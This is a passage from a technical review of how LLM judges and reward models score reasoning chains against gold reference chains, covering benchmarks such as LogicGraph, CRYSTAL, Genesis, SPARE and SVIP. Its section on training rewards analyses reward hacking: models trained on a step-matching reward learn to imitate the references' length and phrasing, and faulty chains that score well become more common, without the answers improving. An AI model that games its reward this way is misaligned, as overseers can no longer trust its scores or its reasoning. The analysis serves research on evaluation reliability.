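Bi and colleagues conclude that judges overestimate reasoning quality, and cite scores from 6.35 to 9.85. But the highest of these come from comparing human chains with their own expansions, which should score well. Scores for o1's chains reach only 8.35, though that is still high for chains most of which led to wrong answers. When DeepSeek-R1 70B compared both o1's chains and the human chains with the expanded reference, it scored o1's only 0.55 lower.

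Expanding the reference raised o1's scores from all three judges, so a more detailed reference doesn't necessarily make a judge stricter. A longer reference may contain more details, such as mentions of rotation or symmetry, that a faulty chain can share with a sound one.

The conclusion is limited because the judges had to rate alignment, and a chain that finds the right pattern but picks the wrong option could deserve a fairly high score. The number of faulty chains is also uncertain, since people marked only o1's answers in this test. Because every score involved a reference, the test can't show whether the human chains made the judges more accurate. It does show that a damaged chain can get a high mark even when the judge has a gold chain, a fault that *LlamaV-o1* attributes to reference-free scoring.

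Showing the judges o1's chosen option and the right answer should have lowered the scores, since most of o1's choices were wrong. But scores from the two DeepSeek judges rose by 0.25 to 1.45 points. Bi and colleagues suspect that a stated choice makes the reasoning look more complete. Scores from the third judge, Llama, fell by 0.15 to 0.25 points.

VERIFY also shows what references for images tend to miss. Bi and colleagues compare three stages of a model's reasoning with the human chain, but they have no reference that covers everything a model says it sees, because checking each response by hand would take too much work. They instead measure how often a model mentions visual elements that other models also mention. If four out of five models misread the 2021 bar as 45, this measure would count the misreading as a shared element.

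The closest evidence for judges that see the image comes from the premise-verification test on VisualProcessBench, where a list of extracted facts brought the judge closer to the human step labels. Because the list was a description rather than a gold chain, the result supports giving the judge visual facts more than giving it a solution.

### Alternative proofs and missing premises

In logic, a program can determine which proofs are valid without relying on anyone's preferred proof. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created the 900 text problems in *LogicGraph* by working backward from each conclusion, adding premises that could lead to it by standard rules of inference. Each problem has between 2 and 19 minimal proofs, meaning sets of premises that prove the conclusion but no longer do so if any premise is removed. The theorem prover Prover9 checked the steps.

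In one problem, the solver has to prove that a research team completed a study of wheat. One proof takes two steps. The team has advanced sensors, so spring fieldwork would let it complete the study. It did its fieldwork in spring or summer, and summer fieldwork also leads to completion, so it completed the study. Another proof takes three steps. The team didn't violate its ethics protocol, so it followed it. Teams that follow the protocol don't publish preliminary findings, so this one didn't. It would have published them if it hadn't completed the study, so it completed the study.

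Both proofs are valid, but they share only the conclusion. If the first were the gold chain, strict matching would give the second a precision of 1/3, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.4. Reasoning about an image can branch in the same way, as chains A and B do.

How often this causes false rejections depends on which routes models take. Wu and colleagues asked models for as many separate proofs as possible. On average, Gemini 3 Pro found 59.6% of the valid ones and o3 found 17.9%. In one problem, o3 submitted several solutions that all used the same proof. If most models use the same route, a single gold chain will cause few false rejections when the annotators recorded that route, but the judge could reject nearly every sound chain when they recorded a different one.

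Wu and colleagues also compared the verdicts of five proof-checking methods with those of human experts. Three of the methods were language models that judged proofs using a reference. In the other two, a language model only translated each step into formal logic, and Prover9 then decided whether the step followed from the premises it cited.

| Method | Reference | Agreement on steps | Agreement on whole proofs |
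|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge | Yes | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge, with extended reasoning | Yes | 87.2% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro as judge | Yes | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as translator, with Prover9 | No | 97.6% | 94.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as translator, with Prover9 | No | 98.8% | 95.2% |

The same DeepSeek model disagreed with experts on about 23% of steps when it judged them with a reference, but on about 1% when it translated them for Prover9 to check. Leaving the verdict to a reliable checker evidently helped far more than providing a reference. The effect of the reference is unknown, because no language model judged the proofs without one. The figures also don't separate proofs that followed the reference from valid proofs that took another route.

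Wu and colleagues describe both kinds of judging error through individual cases, which don't show how often each kind occurs. In one false rejection, a solution combined several logical operations in one step. It concluded that there was no infection because at least one of two statements was true and each ruled out an infection. Prover9 accepted the step, but DeepSeek as a judge rejected it.

In the missed error, a solution concluded that something was under control because a system was operational and dispensers were present. It didn't cite the rule that connects these facts to the conclusion. Prover9 rejected the step because the conclusion doesn't formally follow from what the solution cited. The language-model judges accepted it. A lenient reader might too, because the missing rule was among the problem's premises.

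*C2-Faith* (2026) tests this leniency on text chains by deleting a varying share of the middle steps. All the judges scored the incomplete chains too highly. To measure both kinds of error for one judge, the study also replaces a step with one that doesn't follow and counts how often the judge flags it, then restores the original step and counts how often the judge still flags an error. Running this test with and without a gold chain would directly show how a reference changes both error rates.

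A gold chain could make the leniency worse. Suppose a model writes "sales in 2021 were 40; the rise is 30" and never gives the figure for 2023. A judge given chain A can fill in the missing 70 without noticing the gap, even though the model may have misread the 2023 bar or guessed the rise. No study here tests this, but it fits the pattern Wu and colleagues describe, in which judges supply what a solution omitted.

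The accuracy of the Prover9 method doesn't carry over to images. In LogicGraph, the problem states every premise in words, so a program can check whether a solution adds one. A chart doesn't list its premises. If a translator turned "sales in 2021 were 45" and "sales in 2023 were 75" into premises, the prover would correctly confirm that the rise is 30, and chain C would pass. To check those premises, the prover would need the true bar heights, which amount to a reference description.

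### When the judge and the reference disagree

All of this assumes that the reference is right and that the judge follows it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tests the second assumption by replacing the reference answers to text questions with ones that conflict with what the judges learned in training. The judges often failed to grade by the new reference, although that was their task.

Ignoring a reference helps when the reference is wrong but causes mistakes when the judge is wrong. Suppose an annotator had misread both bars in the bar chart and made chain C the gold chain. A judge that followed it would make two false rejections in chain A and miss both errors in chain C. A judge that relied on its own correct reading would avoid all four mistakes. But if the gold chain were correct and the judge misread the bars in the same way, ignoring the reference would lead it to make those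 four mistakes.

A simple calculation shows when a reference helps on a step that it covers. Let q be the chance that the judge gives the right verdict on its own, r the chance that the reference leads to the right verdict, and f the share of cases in which the judge follows the reference:

Chance of a right verdict = fr + (1 − f)q

The reference helps only if r is greater than q. A weak judge with q = 0.6 that follows a good reference (r = 0.95) in 80% of cases would be right 88% of the time. But Yeadon and colleagues found fault with 16 of the 99 official answers they reviewed closely. If references were no more reliable than that, r would be about 0.84, and a strong judge with q = 0.9 that followed them equally often would drop to 85%.

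The formula assumes that f is the same whether or not the judge agrees with the reference, but *Judging Against the Reference* suggests that f changes. Its findings come from text questions with deliberately implausible references, and it doesn't claim that other kinds of grading have the same problem. A text-only judge can't see how high a bar in a chart is, so it will probably accept the reference's figure. An image-conditioned judge has its own reading of the image, which will conflict with the reference most often on details the judge misreads, where it most needs to defer to the reference.

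## What happens when the score becomes a training reward

If a scorer only ranks models, its errors distort the ranking. If it supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, they change the model. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training method, the model writes several responses to one question, and each response gets an advantage:

Advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

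Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A scorer that is equally lenient toward all responses does no harm, because the group average rises by the same amount. A scorer does harm when it rates some responses above others for a bad reason. Even a small difference can have a large effect, because the advantage formula divides by the spread of the rewards.

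Training can also make a rare fault common. Suppose 1% of a model's chains contain a fault that happens to raise the score, and each round of training multiplies the odds of that fault by 1.5. After ten rounds, 37% of the chains contain it. A test on the original model's chains would hardly reveal the problem, because so few of them contain the fault.

### Paying for a match with the gold chain

Barrios and Jin turned CRYSTAL's step matching into a reward, which they call the Causal Process Reward:

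- If the answer is right, reward = 0.65 + 0.35 × step F1
- If the answer is wrong, reward = 0.3 × 0.35 × step F1

A right answer with no matching steps gets a reward of 0.65, while a wrong answer with perfectly matching steps gets only 0.105. Barrios and Jin call the reward multiplicative because the value of the steps depends on whether the answer is right. But among chains with the right answer, the reward adds credit for the steps to credit for the answer, and a lucky guess still gets most of the maximum.

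The benchmark's sentence encoder was too slow and unstable for training, so the reward matches steps by shared words. It divides the number of words two steps share by the square root of the product of their lengths, and counts them as a match if the result is above 0.3. The table applies this rule to the bar chart, with chain A as the gold chain.

| Chain | Matched steps | Step F1 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
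| A (gold) | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B (adds two yearly increases) | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1.00 |
| C (misreads both bars) | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Sound chain that counts the chart's horizontal lines | 1 of 3 | 1/3 | 0.77 |
| A's two readings, then "the rise is 40" | 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.105 |

Chain B avoids a false rejection only because its wording resembles chain A's. "Sales in 2022 exceeded 2021 by 15" shares three words with "sales in 2021 were 40", which gives a similarity of 0.51. Chain C's misreadings have a similarity of 0.8 and receive the full reward.

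Suppose the model's five chains for this question are three copies of A, one of C, and the one that counts lines. The first four each get an advantage of +0.5, and the last gets −2. Training would make the misread chain more likely and the sound alternative less likely. The advantages would be the same even if the rewards differed by only 0.01.

### Higher Match F1 after training

Barrios and Jin trained two small models on 30,312 questions. In their curriculum version, the model first trains on answers and format alone, then on the full reward, starting with questions that have short reference chains. The results below are for CRYSTAL's test questions, scored with the usual sentence encoder.

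| Model and reward | Accuracy | Match F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, before training | 39.9% | 0.480 | 0.898 | 0.347 |
| Answer only | 44.3% | 0.429 | 0.803 | 0.308 |
| Sum of separate answer, step and format rewards | 44.9% | 0.426 | 0.983 | 0.284 |
| Causal Process Reward | 41.4% | 0.633 | 0.975 | 0.489 |
| Causal Process Reward with curriculum | 47.5% | 0.633 | 0.963 | 0.493 |
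| InternVL3.5-4B, before training | 37.6% | 0.432 | 0.895 | 0.325 |
| Causal Process Reward with curriculum | 45.8% | 0.833 | 0.903 | 0.811 |

Without the curriculum, the reward raised Qwen's Match F1 by 0.153 but its accuracy by only 1.55 points, so a model can evidently learn to match the references without getting much better at answering. Adding the curriculum raised accuracy by another 6 points without changing Match F1. Rewarding answers alone raised accuracy by 4.45 points but lowered Match F1. Training with the answer-only and summed rewards became unstable and ended early, so their figures come from each run's best checkpoint.

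Longer chains explain nearly all of InternVL's seemingly more impressive rise in Match F1. Its chains grew from 3.75 to 9.49 steps, a factor of 2.53, and its recall grew by a factor of 2.50. Precision barely changed, meaning the matcher accepted steps at about the same rate as before.

The training references come from the same four models and the same clustering procedure as the test references, but they don't go through automated validation and human review. A model that learned their typical length, level of detail and phrasing would therefore get a higher test score even if its reasoning stayed the same. A penalty for unusually long chains compares each chain with a running median. If all the chains gradually get longer, the median rises too, and the penalty may never apply.

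A comparison with larger models also suggests imitation. After training, InternVL3.5-4B has a higher Match F1 than GPT-5 (0.833 against 0.612), although its accuracy is 12 percentage points lower. It was trained for only 400 steps, half of them with the step reward. That is probably enough to learn a style, but it is unlikely to have made a small model reason better than GPT-5.

Some of the improvement may still be real. On one shape puzzle, InternVL originally wrote five steps and chose the wrong option. After training, it checked each option against the puzzle's three conditions in 17 steps and answered correctly. Its overall accuracy also rose by 8.15 points. But Barrios and Jin don't report an answer-only run for InternVL, so it is unknown how much the step reward contributed to that gain.

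Other examples show the weakness of matching by words. Before training, Qwen solved a geometry problem by calculating a width of 10, a length of 20 and an area of 200. Afterwards it named the right operations, left out the calculations and answered 100. In another problem, the trained InternVL covered all 12 reference steps but counted four swaps instead of three. Barrios and Jin acknowledge that their reward can't detect wrong numbers in a step.

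Giving the steps more weight doesn't help. On questions held out from the training data, raising the step weight from 0.35 to 0.80, and lowering the answer weight to match, cut accuracy from 82.7% to 74.8%. Match F1 stayed almost the same (0.728 and 0.721).

### Combining a gold chain with a rubric

*Genesis* (2026) rewards coherence as well as agreement with a gold chain. To produce training questions, its pipeline edits photographs so that the right answer changes, then has Gemini 3.1 Pro write a short gold chain from the new image, question and answer. The reward adds scores for the answer, the format and a rubric with three parts:

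- Logical validity is whether each step follows from what came before.
- Completeness is how well the response covers the gold chain. A program pairs similar steps in order, and a gold step without a partner counts as zero.
- Process consistency is whether neighbouring steps avoid contradictions and circular reasoning.

The answer has the largest weight and the format has the smallest. The rubric makes the false rejection of chain B less severe, because B should get full marks for validity and consistency and lose marks only for completeness. If these three parts have equal weight and B's first two steps earn nothing for similarity, B's rubric score is (1 + 1 + 1/3)/3 = 0.78.

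Chain C could still score nearly 1, because the judge, Qwen3-32B, is given only text, and the similarity measure used to compute completeness may not detect wrong numbers. Like recall, completeness also does not penalize extra false statements.

*Genesis* compares the rubric with an answer-only reward on the same data, using a 32-billion-parameter model. The rubric added 2.2 points on LogicVista, 1.5 on ZeroBench-Sub and 1.25 on EMMA, three tests of visual reasoning, but at most 0.2 on MathVista, MMMU and MMMU-Pro. On MMMU-Pro, the whole method raised accuracy from 47.9% to 66.5%, but the answer-only reward reached 66.4%, so the rubric contributed almost none of the improvement.

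Training the model to copy the gold chains before reinforcement learning made it worse on math-heavy benchmarks. *Genesis* attributes this to the model becoming too rigid to discover other valid derivations. The completeness score could have a similar but milder effect, since it also rewards following the gold chain.

### Using gold chains to label steps

A gold chain can instead help train a process reward model, which then scores new chains without a reference. *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025) does this for text problems. A language model receives the question, a candidate solution and a gold solution. For each candidate step, it identifies the relevant parts of the question and of both solutions, explains its judgment, and labels the step right or wrong. It can compare one candidate step with several gold steps, so a step that merges them need not be marked wrong.

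Rizvi and colleagues compared both these labels and labels from sampled continuations with human labels. On MATH problems, both methods were about 76% accurate, but they made different mistakes. The error rates below follow from the published recall figures.

| Source of the label | Gold steps needed to judge the step | Correct steps labelled wrong | Wrong steps labelled correct |
|---|---|---|---|
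| Gold solution | One | 16% | 30% |
| Gold solution | Several | 19% | 33% |
| Sampled continuations | One | 33% | 15% |
| Sampled continuations | Several | 49% | 13% |

In this comparison, using the gold solution caused fewer false rejections than using continuations. The labeller can accept a step that follows from the question or from the candidate's other steps, even if the gold solution doesn't contain it. Continuations can fail even after a sound step if the problem is hard. The comparison covers only 56 MATH problems, and the results would probably change if a different model wrote the continuations.

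The scorers trained on these labels were lenient too. On MATH problems from ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step, the version based on Qwen2.5-3B recognized 89.2% of the correct solutions but located the first error in 16.0% of the faulty ones. A larger scorer trained on human labels recognized 90.1% of the correct solutions and located the first error in 48.0% of the faulty ones.

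Rizvi and colleagues also used the step labels directly to train models on pairs of solutions. The preferred solution must have the right answer and a higher average step label than the rejected one, which must have a wrong answer. Accuracy was 0.3 to 0.9 points higher than with pairs chosen by answer alone. On image questions, this rule could favour chain C even if the labeller caught both misreadings. C's labels would be −1, −1 and +1, which average higher than the labels of a wrong-answer chain with three errors. Rizvi and colleagues leave images to future work.

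### Rewards without a gold chain

A reference-free reward can shorten chains, whereas CRYSTAL's reward lengthens them. Honghao Chen and colleagues used their trained step scorer to choose preferred and rejected chains, weighting the average step score at 20% and the final answer's score at 80%. Chains first became shorter, then slowly grew. When chains were chosen only by whether the answer was right, they grew from the start. Adding steps doesn't in itself raise an average step score, and one doubtful step lowers it. Under CRYSTAL, extra steps can raise the reward because the references are long.

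Training with the step scorer also led to better answers. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 63.0% when its scores were the GRPO reward and 61.2% when the reward depended only on the answer. But the scorer learned partly from continuations, so it may still accept misreadings of the image that cancel each other out.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal CoT Reward Model Stepwise by Visual Program*, avoid that problem by deriving step labels from computer programs. Their method, SVIP, works as follows:

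1. GPT-4o mini writes a program that answers a question about an image, one block of code at a time.
2. The program runs, and each block produces a result, such as a detected object or a count.
3. Each block gets three labels. Relevance means that it runs without an error, logic that it passes tests of its format and logical operations, and attribute that other models confirm what its vision tools reported.
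4. A multimodal model rewrites each block and its result as a reasoning step, which keeps the three labels.

The labels don't depend on a particular route or on the final answer. If a program read the 2021 bar as 45 and another model read it as 40, the step would get a negative attribute label whatever the final answer was. SVIP could therefore catch the misreading in chain C, unless the models shared it. The relevance label is less useful, because code that reads the chart's title also runs without an error.

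Gao and colleagues report 83% similarity between these labels and human ones, but they don't separate false rejections from missed errors. Their best trained scorer agreed with SVIP's own test labels on 92.3% of relevance judgments, but only 61.0% for logic and 58.9% for attributes, the label that covers misread images. They still report better results on reasoning benchmarks when its scores guide training.

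SR-MCR needs no step labels at all. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarded Multimodal Coherent Reasoning Across Diverse Visual Domains*, combine five cues, which they compute from the model's output and the image with existing tools:

- the average similarity in meaning between each sentence of the reasoning and the model's own answer
- the word overlap between the reasoning and that answer
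- the share of two-word sequences that aren't repeats
- the best match between each thing the chain names and any region of the image
- the average, over neighbouring steps, of min(e, 1 − c), where e is the probability that the first step entails the second and c the probability that it contradicts it

Chain A would do badly on the last cue. The sales for 2021 don't entail the sales for 2023, and the sales for 2023 alone don't entail the rise, so both pairs should score near 0. A chain that states the answer and then paraphrases it could score near 1, and it would also do well on the first two cues. None of the cues compares 45 with the height of the bar. The reward doesn't check the answer either, although a small labelled set can help set the weights.

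A further factor lowers the reward for responses the model is confident in. In Zhang and colleagues' example settings, this factor is 0.38 when the model is certain of its response and approaches 1 as uncertainty grows. A correct chain the model is confident in can therefore receive a lower reward than a faulty one it is uncertain about.

Despite these weaknesses, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 74.8% to 81.4%. The method also generates several responses at test time and ranks them by the same reward, so some of the gain may come from selection rather than training.

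### Checking the trained chains with another scorer

To test independently whether training made the steps more often true, people or a scorer with different weaknesses could judge steps from before and after training. Higher answer accuracy doesn't show that the steps improved, and a higher reward shows only that training worked as intended.

Barrios and Jin come closest, because they train with word overlap and test with a sentence encoder. But both measures compare chains with references from the same pipeline, and neither uses the image. *Genesis* reports only answer accuracy for its trained models. Honghao Chen and colleagues also compare their rewards by answer accuracy, and they test the scorer on held-out labels of the same kind it was trained on. The main results for SR-MCR are also answer accuracies.

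A useful check would be to mix InternVL's chains from before and after training and have people label the steps without knowing which version of the model wrote them. The check should measure both the number of wrong steps per chain and the share of steps that are wrong, because the chains are longer after training. If 10% of steps were wrong both times, the average chain would contain about 0.4 wrong steps before training and 0.9 after.
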